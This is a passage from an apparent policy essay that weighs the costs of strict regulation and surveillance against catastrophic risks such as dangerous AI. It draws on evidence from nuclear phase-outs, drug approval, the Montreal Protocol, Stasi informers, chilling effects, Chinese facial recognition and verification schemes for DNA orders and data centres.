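A survey of 933 Australians found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Flying kills about 150 people a year. A 1% yearly chance of extinction, the lower of Jones's invented figures, amounts to 82 million expected deaths a year, about 550,000 times as many. Noetel (2026) reports from the same survey that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

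These answers show that people want AI to be very safe, but not what they would give up for it. Respondents can ask for AI to be as safe as flying without giving anything up. The same people drive cars, which are far more dangerous than aircraft, because driving is useful. They might also accept more danger from AI if the question mentioned a cure for cancer, or less if it mentioned their children.

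There is more survey evidence on how large people think the danger is. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before a talk on the subject at Harvard, attendees answered a similar question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they don't represent the public.

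With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, Jones's limit on acceptable risk is 4.9%. The decision is then a close call on the median researcher's estimate of the risk, and a clear refusal on the mean. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would be 29% and both estimates would favour going ahead, though the Harvard audience should still refuse.

### What would settle the question

Evidence could resolve some of this disagreement. A better survey would ask each person to choose between a future with slower growth and later medicines and one with a stated chance of extinction, and would vary the numbers at random. It would include people in poor countries as well as rich ones. Half the questions could describe a disaster that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity, and the other half a disaster with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk of death would be the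 same in both, so comparing the answers would show how much more people fear extinction than a disaster that leaves survivors.

Medical research could show whether doctors can slow ageing without dangerous AI. The answer matters more to Jones's limits than any plausible growth rate. Safety researchers could measure how much each extra million dollars reduces dangerous behaviour in existing systems, although success with those would not guarantee success with stronger ones. The probability of extinction is the hardest input to check, because no one can observe how often it happens.

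Evidence cannot determine how much the interests of future generations count. This matters less for modest precautions than for strict ones, because a modest programme would be worth the money to the people paying for it if it were as effective as Shulman and Thornley expect. Whether a worldwide ban is worthwhile also depends on how much progress it would prevent, and the regulation of earlier technologies offers some evidence on that.

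## What strict regulation of earlier technologies cost

The best measurements of these costs come from nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once and set a date for closing the rest, and Japan had stopped all of its reactors within 14 months. Both governments acted because they feared another accident, not because running costs had changed, so economists can treat the closures almost as an experiment.

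### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

In a 2020 draft of *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, fuel prices and power-plant output to predict what each German plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to local air pollution. The Washington Examiner reported these early results under the headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published paper (Jarvis et al., 2022) lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the headline's figure for deaths is probably too high as well.

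That is roughly €40 to €100 a year for each German. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage each year for older American reactors. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017 would together have had a 0.05% chance of core damage each year. If every such accident cost €200 billion, a little more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima, the closures saved €100 million a year in expected damage. That is a thirtieth of the lowest estimate of their cost. Including savings on waste storage would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

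The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the reactors would otherwise have stayed open. An earlier government had already planned to close them all by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended their lives. Modelling how plants run from hour to hour is also more reliable than guessing which plants companies would have built over a decade. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that the result holds through 2019 even after allowing for faster investment in renewables, but he accepts that the benefits of fewer accidents and less waste are hard to measure. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), published by the campaign group WePlanet, gives a higher and less reliable estimate of 24,000 premature deaths from the extra coal.

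In Japan the deaths came from cold, because halting nuclear power made electricity more expensive and most homes depend on it for heating. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) compared regions that had depended on nuclear power for 44% of their electricity with regions that had hardly used it. As power companies switched to imported fuel, household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only about 15% where there had been little nuclear power to replace. People used about 3% less electricity for each 10% rise in price.

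Neidell and colleagues then compared monthly deaths in 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They attribute 1,280 deaths in these cities over four years to the higher prices. Assuming the rest of the country responded in the same way, they estimate more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. They compare these figures with about 130 deaths that other researchers project from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation.

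The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on the extrapolation, since the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from the accident. Expensive oil also pushed prices up in those years for reasons unrelated to the reactors, but the estimate leaves out air pollution from the extra fuel. More importantly, stopping the reactors could not undo the accident, so the 4,500 deaths should be compared with those that future accidents would have caused, which nobody observed.

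### Deaths avoided and forgone worldwide

Estimates for the whole world, or for decades of American history, require much bolder comparisons. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, the NASA climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many lives nuclear power had saved. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) studied the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries whose reactor building had followed a similar path before the accident. Makarin and colleagues studied the slowdown in reactor building after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, using satellite measurements of air pollution in cities near new plants.

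| Estimate | Imagined alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen | Coal and gas replace all nuclear power, 1971–2009 | 1.84 million deaths avoided |
| Poberejsky and Gex | No Three Mile Island accident; 200 more American reactors | 2.3 million deaths that the United States could have avoided |
| Makarin and colleagues | Plant building continues at its pre-Chernobyl rate; 389 more plants | 318 million years of life forgone |

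The first row measures what nuclear power achieved, not the losses from regulation. The figure also depends on which fuels would have replaced nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* gives the mix as 95% coal and 5% gas, and more gas would have meant fewer deaths. Still, Kharecha and Hansen attribute only 4,900 deaths to nuclear power, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013), so even with a large error in the estimate, nuclear power would be far safer than coal.

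The estimates in the other two rows are much less reliable. Poberejsky and Gex assume that without the accident, more patents would have made American reactors about three times as powerful. But France and China kept building reactors, and neither has one much above 1.7 gigawatts, compared with nearly 1.5 for the largest designs of the late 1970s. The two papers also attribute much the same shortfall in reactors to different accidents. Makarin and colleagues say the United States would have had 173 more plants without Chernobyl, but American utilities had been cancelling orders since before Three Mile Island because of cost overruns and slow growth in demand.

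The figure of 318 million years of life is hard to reconcile with the first row. If each death from air pollution takes away ten years of life, it equals about 32 million deaths, 17 times as many as Kharecha and Hansen say the world's entire nuclear output prevented. Makarin and colleagues call their paper preliminary and sensibly warn against taking the number literally.

Their evidence on safety is more useful. Because democracies built few new nuclear plants after Chernobyl, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and older reactors have more accidents. By 2014, the average plant's predicted accident risk had risen faster in democracies than in other countries. A rule that makes a new technology very hard to build but leaves the old version in place can therefore prolong state risk, the danger that builds up the longer a situation lasts.

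### Medicines

From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 Congress also made them prove that it worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) projected the market trends of the 1950s forward and estimated that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 law, compared with the 16 they did introduce. He then used the judgements of medical experts to estimate how much money the law saved patients by keeping useless drugs off the market, and concluded that patients lost much more by going without good drugs. He estimated that the net harm was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

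The law caused only part of the fall. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, where the law did not apply. Perhaps researchers everywhere had already made the easier discoveries. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved it, which is still a serious loss. Some of the lost drugs, however, were not worth having. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found about 1,050 ineffective.

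Supporters of strict testing usually point to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer working under the law that preceded the stricter rules of 1962, kept asking for more evidence, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. West Germany had about 5,000 affected children, and the American population was more than three times as large, so her persistence may have spared over 15,000. The libertarian Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide, because the usual animal tests would have missed the danger. That weakens the case for those rules, but hardly the case for having an official review a drug cautiously before millions of people take it.

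From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The agency kept its standards of proof, so the estimates show the harm from slow review of drugs that had already been tested, and they aren't evidence that less testing would have saved lives.

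The economist Casey Mulligan reaches a similar conclusion about the Covid-19 vaccines in *Peltzman Revisited*, finding that faster approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The pandemic was an especially favourable case for speed, because thousands of people were dying each day and much of the economy was shut. He also finds that when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs, the gain from lower prices outweighed the harm from weaker incentives to invent new ones. So fewer new drugs do not always leave patients worse off.

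### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced it around 2000 as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, defended their earlier estimate that delaying the rice had lost India about 1.4 million years of life in a decade.

They treated approval as an irreversible decision under uncertainty, in which a government may sensibly wait for more information even when the benefits look larger than the costs. They calculated that the costs must have seemed to be at least $199 million a year for waiting to make sense, or about $1,400 for every year of life lost. They took this figure as an indicator of the economic power of the crop's opponents.

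The calculation assumes that Golden Rice was ready and lacked only permission, but the first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one did not appear until 2005. A later variety yielded poorly in Philippine field trials, and breeders had to switch to another. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover therefore attributed the delay more to problems with the plants than to activists. Defenders of Golden Rice reply that regulation made these setbacks worse, because each genetic insertion needed its own costly safety file. Breeders had to choose one insertion early and lost years when it performed poorly.

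Both explanations are partly true, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is best read as the cost of not having Golden Rice, with regulation responsible for an unknown share. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, a setback that is hard to attribute to problems with the plants.

### Regulation and innovation in general

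Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied how rules affect invention across the French economy, which studies of a single technology can't show. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Firms just below that size innovate less than the general pattern predicts. When demand for their products grows, they also respond with fewer new patents than other firms do, presumably because success would make them large enough for those laws to apply.

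The three economists fitted a model of growth to these data and estimated that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5 to 6%. The loss was in small improvements rather than radical inventions, since a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for a bigger invention.

If economic growth fell in the same proportion, a rate of 2% a year would become about 1.9%. The loss would be significant over decades, but it is only a fifth of the half-point assumed in the hypothetical example of a worldwide rule. The French result is better evidence about the ordinary burden of regulation than about a ban, because French labour law makes it more expensive for a firm to grow but doesn't forbid any line of research. The economy-wide figure also comes from the model, and patent counts leave out many inventions.

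### A worldwide rule that was cheap

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out, and every country eventually joined. Governments consented to the protocol, so it was not quite strict global regulation, but members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which made refusal expensive.

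In 1988 the United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals, would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer over nearly two centuries. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and the gains to fisheries, farming and building materials at $459 billion, not counting lives saved. Spread over the period, the cost was about $3 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of world output at the time.

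Phasing out CFCs was so cheap mainly because there were substitutes. Chemical companies could make other coolants, and some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or stop cleaning them altogether. A few companies made nearly all CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter and expected to profit from selling replacements. The harm was also visible, since scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and soon had good evidence of what caused it. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones to switch.

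Enforcing the ban on CFCs required no surveillance of individuals, because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

Phasing out CFCs also had some less obvious drawbacks. When the United States banned asthma inhalers that used them, patients' average payment for a common type rose from about $14 to $25. Many of the replacement coolants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments had to negotiate another phase-out.

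The benefits of restricting CFCs are projections too, but they are unusually reliable because scientists can simulate atmospheric chemistry far better than anyone can simulate a terrorist with a new pathogen. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing each year and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

### Why some costs grow and others shrink

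The cost of CFC rules fell as engineers found cheaper substitutes, but the cost of developing a drug rose. According to an earlier paper from the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Prices in general had nearly doubled, so the real increase in cost was perhaps five- to tenfold, and some of it occurred because the science had become harder.

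Nuclear costs rose in a similar way. Makarin and colleagues describe regulators adding requirements during construction. The estimated price of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. Wages and construction experience also differ between the two countries, so regulation explains only part of the gap.

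The cost of complying with regulation seems most likely to grow where a developer must prove to an official that each new product is safe. If the official approves a harmful drug, people know whom to blame, but patients who die for lack of a good drug rarely know that it could have existed. The official therefore has more reason to add a test than to remove one. By contrast, a rule that restricts a particular substance but lets companies choose how to replace it gives them a reason to find cheaper ways to comply.

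A strict rule also becomes harder to repeal once a rival industry profits from it, whatever the evidence on safety. Makarin and colleagues found that British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave many more speeches against nuclear power after Chernobyl, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The miner-sponsored members showed no greater interest in health or clean air. Governments can still reduce the burden of a rule later, as the faster drug reviews show, but that took Congress thirty years.

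### From ordinary hazards to catastrophic ones

The measured costs are small compared with those of a global catastrophe. Neidell and colleagues cite a government estimate that replacing nuclear power cost Japan 0.65% of its output a year. If a worldwide rule cost the same share, that would be about $760 billion a year. With each life valued at $10 million, the rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 15% of humanity by at least 1 in 16,000. At $1 million a life, closer to what people in poorer countries could pay, the reduction would have to be at least 1 in 1,600.

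Those thresholds are low, but the Japanese figure may understate the losses from such a rule. Japan could burn gas instead of uranium, and Germany could import electricity. People would lose far more from a ban on a technology with no good substitute, such as a general method of curing diseases. National rules also leave other countries free to keep developing a technology. Americans eventually benefited from medicines that companies had first sold in Europe, but a worldwide ban would stop development everywhere.

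A worldwide rule would also remove the comparisons researchers need to measure its cost. Peltzman's critics could compare against Britain, and the Japanese study needed regions that had relied very little on nuclear power. If every country stops at once, nobody can see what an unregulated country would have invented. Even the best existing studies count products that already existed, such as reactors, or the number of new drugs. They don't measure the value of what researchers might have discovered in a field that was closed.

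Governments could learn a lot about a rule before making it universal. If they introduced it at different times in different places, or for randomly chosen categories of research, economists could compare the number and quality of inventions with and without it. Regulators could publish cost forecasts beforehand and check them after five years, and companies could register the projects they abandon and why. For a dangerous technology, the most informative test would be whether safer tools can deliver most of the same benefits, since safer substitutes were the main reason the CFC ban was cheap. If a single laboratory outside the rule could cause the disaster, the trials would have to be limited to less dangerous work. The value of the protection is harder to test. Records of accidents and near misses can show whether a rule makes small failures rarer, but not whether it prevents a failure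 that would kill a billion people.

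## What surveillance does to freedom, trust and economic life

Enforcing a worldwide ban on work that can be done in a spare room means watching people. The best evidence of what such surveillance does to a society comes from East Germany.

### East Germany's informers

In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Together they made up more than 1.3% of the population. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 110 million people.

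*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured the effects of Stasi surveillance that remained after Germany reunited in 1990. It compared neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders. These counties had the same laws, because districts could not make their own, but often had different densities of informers, because each district's Stasi office decided how intensively to spy. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties could have been misleading, since the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already different.

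The three economists compared such pairs of counties. To exclude purely local reasons for spying, they used only the part of each difference in informer density that they could predict from the density elsewhere in the district. Before the war, the paired counties had not differed systematically in religion, voter turnout, unemployment or self-employment.

The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more spying, or about 14 extra informers per 10,000 people, compared with an average of 38.

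| Outcome after reunification | Effect of more spying |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |

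The study grouped people by where they had lived in 1989, even if they moved later. Those from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics from the start, but the gaps in income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. This order fits the economists' explanation that a loss of trust damaged economic life. The economic effects were still detectable in the late 2000s, though most effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later. Lichter and colleagues published the study in 2021 with the same main conclusions.

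The result for trust depends heavily on the border method. Across all counties, people were slightly more trusting where there had been more informers, and the relationship reverses only in comparisons between neighbouring counties. The economists suggest that the overall pattern arose because the Stasi posted more informers where civic life was stronger. That is plausible, but anyone who doubts the border method has little reason to believe the result.

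The Stasi also kept suspected dissidents out of university and blocked their promotions. Lichter and colleagues find that lower educational attainment explains much of the economic damage. They attribute the lower attainment to lost trust, since people who trust others less may invest less in their own education, but barring students from university would also lower attainment. Allowing for political arrests did not change the results, but the study can't fully separate the effects of surveillance from those of the education and career punishments it made possible.

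If a worldwide system lowered everyone's earnings by the same 5%, and earnings are about half of world output, the loss would be roughly $3 trillion a year. That is more than twice the estimated price of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, so the equipment could be the smaller part of the total cost. The comparison is very rough. Software might do less damage than informers because nobody is betrayed by a friend, but it would also monitor everyone all the time.

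### What people stop reading and saying

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether people then avoided reading about terrorism, even though doing so was legal. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

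A statistical model that allowed for existing trends showed an immediate drop in views of over 30%, after which views resumed their earlier growth. But one article, on Hamas, had attracted huge numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney excluded that article, the immediate drop shrank to just under 25%, and views afterwards declined instead of growing.

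Penney's findings, which he later called "clear and compelling evidence" in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, are good evidence of a sudden drop, but the case for a lasting one depends on leaving out a single article. He compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, but had no true control group because the disclosures could affect every internet user. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the drop.

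Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the same period. The first version of their paper, summarised by The Living Library, covered 282 search terms in eleven countries and found fewer searches for words that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) noted that the decline was slight and only clear in the United States, and called some readers' conclusion that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration".

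Experiments can isolate the effect of feeling watched. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a news article on a sensitive subject every three days for six weeks. They randomly varied whether each article described how companies or governments collect people's data or covered the same subject without mentioning data collection. After reading about data collection, people rated their comfort with sharing an opinion online 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information fell by 13%.

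These effects are small, but the treatment was also small. Participants already felt heavily watched, and the articles raised that feeling only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more reminder of surveillance, and did not compare a watched society with a free one.

People in Kazakhstan became less willing to answer political questions after being reminded that the government might be watching them online. The government there has imprisoned protesters and briefly made people install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people and told a random group that the government might be able to see what they did online. Without this warning, about 30% of people refused to answer questions about protest and the war in Ukraine. The warning raised refusals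 by 3.3 percentage points overall, by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else. It therefore most deterred the people best informed about politics, though they still answered more often than others overall.

Karpa also promised another group that encryption would protect their answers, but the promise had no measurable effect. One sentence in a survey is a weak test of whether encryption reassures people. Still, a government that builds strong privacy protections into a surveillance system can't assume that people will feel free to speak.

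Not every study finds that people censor themselves. Festic and colleagues cite a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong that found no direct fall in political expression on Facebook after a harsh national security law took effect. Those with most to fear may have avoided the survey or given cautious answers. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) offers another explanation. It models self-censorship as a response to how closely the authorities watch, how much dissent they tolerate and how severely they punish it. In this model, bold people speak openly under perfect surveillance and everyone else stays silent.

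### Facial recognition in China

Artificial intelligence removes the need for 110 million human watchers. NED (2025), an American foundation that promotes democracy, describes Chinese cities moving from facial-recognition cameras to "city brains", which combine data from many sources. Its mission gives it a reason to emphasise the danger, but there is independent evidence that such technology helps governments control protest.

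In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) linked reports of unrest across China to government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. After a quarter with more unrest, local police bought more of the technology. They also bought sharper cameras, and forces that acquired the systems later hired fewer officers.

To find out whether the purchases worked, the economists needed a cause of protest that did not depend on policing. They used the weather, because some conditions make protest more likely. In places where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition, those conditions led to less unrest than elsewhere. Similar systems bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, which suggests that police use was responsible, not just local wealth or technical skill.

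Dizikes (2023) notes in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* that the economists could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. They also relied on news reports, which a government that suppresses protest may suppress too. However, censorship could explain the whole pattern only if it were more effective in bad weather.

Within two years of winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about 49% more software than before, including programs for ordinary businesses. Suppliers with such contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

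So surveillance can harm the people under it while helping the companies that sell it. The Chinese study doesn't measure changes in trust or in the incomes of the people filmed, and the German one doesn't include a surveillance industry. A worldwide monitoring system would presumably create a large industry with an interest in keeping it, even after the danger had passed.

### Crime and consent

Surveillance cameras prevent some crime. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues combined about 80 evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras, relative to comparable areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no clear effect on violence.

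Denmark achieved a much larger reduction while keeping records on far fewer people. In 2005 it began adding most people charged with a serious offence to its DNA database. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø estimated that registration cut reoffending within a year by up to 42%, presumably because offenders knew the police could identify them.

These are real benefits, but they are a poor guide to whether surveillance can prevent mass destruction. A 13% fall in attempts to release a deadly pathogen, matching the fall in theft, would leave the world almost as exposed as before. Ordinary street cameras fall far short of the near-perfect policing that Bostrom has in mind. Even the Stasi, with one informer for every 120 people, failed to prevent the protests that ended the East German regime in 1989.

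People's willingness to accept surveillance varies widely. Karpa reports that 60.6% of people in China think the government should probably or definitely have the right to monitor all emails and other online exchanges, compared with 31.6% in Kazakhstan. Chinese respondents censor themselves heavily in surveys, so some of that approval may be caution. In democracies, most travellers put up with airport luggage scanners, which check everyone, but only in one place and for a few kinds of object. Disaster prevention can sometimes rely on similarly limited checks.

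### Watching inputs instead of people

Many dangerous projects need something rare that few people have an ordinary reason to own, so inspectors can watch its supply without watching the rest of the population.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. Its inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, seal containers, and install cameras. These checks cost the agency a little over €150 million a year, or about two US cents per person worldwide. The Panopticon would cost about $140 per person, several thousand times as much.

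The difference in lost liberty is at least as large. Suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction, and that software watching everybody identifies all 8,200 of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. Police would then have 8.2 million innocent suspects, a thousand for every real one. If the same software instead checked 100,000 customers of companies that make DNA to order, it would flag about 100 innocent people a year.

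Those 100 people would also lose less privacy. A DNA order shows what a laboratory wants to build, but not whom its staff meet, what they read or how they vote. Anyone who dislikes the checks can choose other work, but nobody could opt out of a system that covered the whole population. Monitoring inputs can still be intrusive for a few people, such as the AI researchers who would face interviews under MIRI's draft treaty.

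Watching inputs protects people only if the checks work. Many DNA companies compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, but in most countries the law doesn't require it. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Fixing this would mean stricter rules for a few hundred companies, a small sacrifice compared with filming everyone's hands.

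### Proving compliance without revealing everything

Governments and companies resist inspections partly because inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Several techniques can reduce this problem by letting an inspector confirm one fact and learn almost nothing else.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test to let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead due for dismantling is genuine without learning its design. Neutrons passing through the warhead would normally create a picture of the inside. Suppose 300 would reach one detector and 700 another. Before the test, the owner secretly loads the first detector with a count of 700 and the second with 300. A genuine warhead brings both to 1,000, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake with a different structure leaves a visible pattern.

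The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which on one known to be genuine. If the owner has altered one set, each round has an even chance of exposing the fraud, so a cheat would get through five rounds only once in 32 attempts.

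DNA companies can use encryption for a similar purpose. A system called SecureDNA compares encrypted fragments of an order with an encrypted list of hazards. The company learns whether there is a match, but the customer's design stays private and nobody can read the list as a guide to making weapons.

Researchers have proposed that data centre operators regularly record a digital fingerprint of the work their chips are doing. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the work, but if the operator later changed the record, the fingerprint would no longer match. Inspectors could choose a few records at random, rerun that part of the work on a secure computer inside the building, and take away only the result of the check. If 1% of the records concealed forbidden training, checking 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. With a million records, more than 99.9% would remain unseen.

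All these methods check only what somebody has declared or submitted. The neutron test can't find a warhead hidden in a cave, and the fingerprints don't cover chips in a secret building. Governments would still need other methods, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, to find undeclared sites. The methods are also at very different stages of development. SecureDNA already screens real orders, but no treaty yet relies on the warhead test or on fingerprints from data centres.

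### When the inputs become ordinary

Monitoring inputs is not enough when a dangerous project is cheap and needs only things that millions of people own. Highly enriched uranium has been difficult to make for 80 years, but other inputs may not stay scarce. Laboratories can already buy desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA. Manufacturers could build screening into each machine, which would keep the checks narrow. But if people could assemble an equally good machine from common parts, governments would have no supplier to regulate.

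Matthew Barnett expects enforcement of a long AI halt to keep expanding, because there would be more places to watch as training became cheaper. If a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by a factor of three each year, training it would cost about $4 million in five years.

| Years from now | Cost | Who could afford it | What inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
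| 0 | $1 billion | a few thousand governments, companies and billionaires | large data centres |
| 6 | about $1 million | tens of millions of firms and rich households | server rooms and rented computers |
| 13 | under $1,000 | billions of people | home computers |

The loss of liberty grows from modest to enormous within 13 years, although the rule does not change. A government that starts by monitoring inputs should therefore decide in advance what to do when this stops working. It could extend surveillance to everyone, or accept that some attempts will go undetected and rely on defensive technologies. Monitoring inputs is most valuable if people use the years it gains to build those defences. Where no good defence exists, as may be true of superintelligent AI, the choice is much harder.

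### Evidence worth collecting

Many cities will install AI-assisted cameras anyway, and governments could measure the effects by choosing at random which districts get them first. Researchers could then compare crime, attendance at meetings, trust and the number of new businesses in districts with and without the cameras. Some districts could use systems that delete everything except evidence of a few serious crimes, with outside experts checking the deletion. If residents there were as guarded as people under ordinary cameras, that would suggest privacy protections do little to reduce the fear of being watched.

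Input monitoring can be tested more directly. Authorised teams could regularly try to buy harmless imitations of dangerous DNA or hide a small, safe training run from inspectors, and governments could publish how often the teams succeeded. The results would show how much protection narrow monitoring provides before anyone argues for broader monitoring.

The slow effects of surveillance are harder to measure. Most experiments last minutes or weeks, but the income gap between heavily and lightly watched East Germans appeared only after about five years of a market economy. Researchers would need to follow the same people for at least a decade, and by then a government might find it hard to take the cameras down.

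## Whether central control can be kept limited and accountable

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them and every plant that could make them to an international authority. The offer is the closest historical case to a test of whether rival states would accept central control of a dangerous technology.

### The Baruch Plan

The offer grew out of a report that the State Department commissioned from experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the experts thought that inspections alone would fail. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium, run the mines, refineries and dangerous plants, and do all research with military uses. Countries could keep nuclear power stations, with fuel and licences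 from it. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him, and Baruch changed it. He left most mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto on atomic matters. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium deposits, and that the Americans were asking them to reveal both before the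 United States decided whether to go ahead.

The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months, that each country punish its own violators and that the veto remain. This would have disarmed the United States before any system of control existed. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended its chances.

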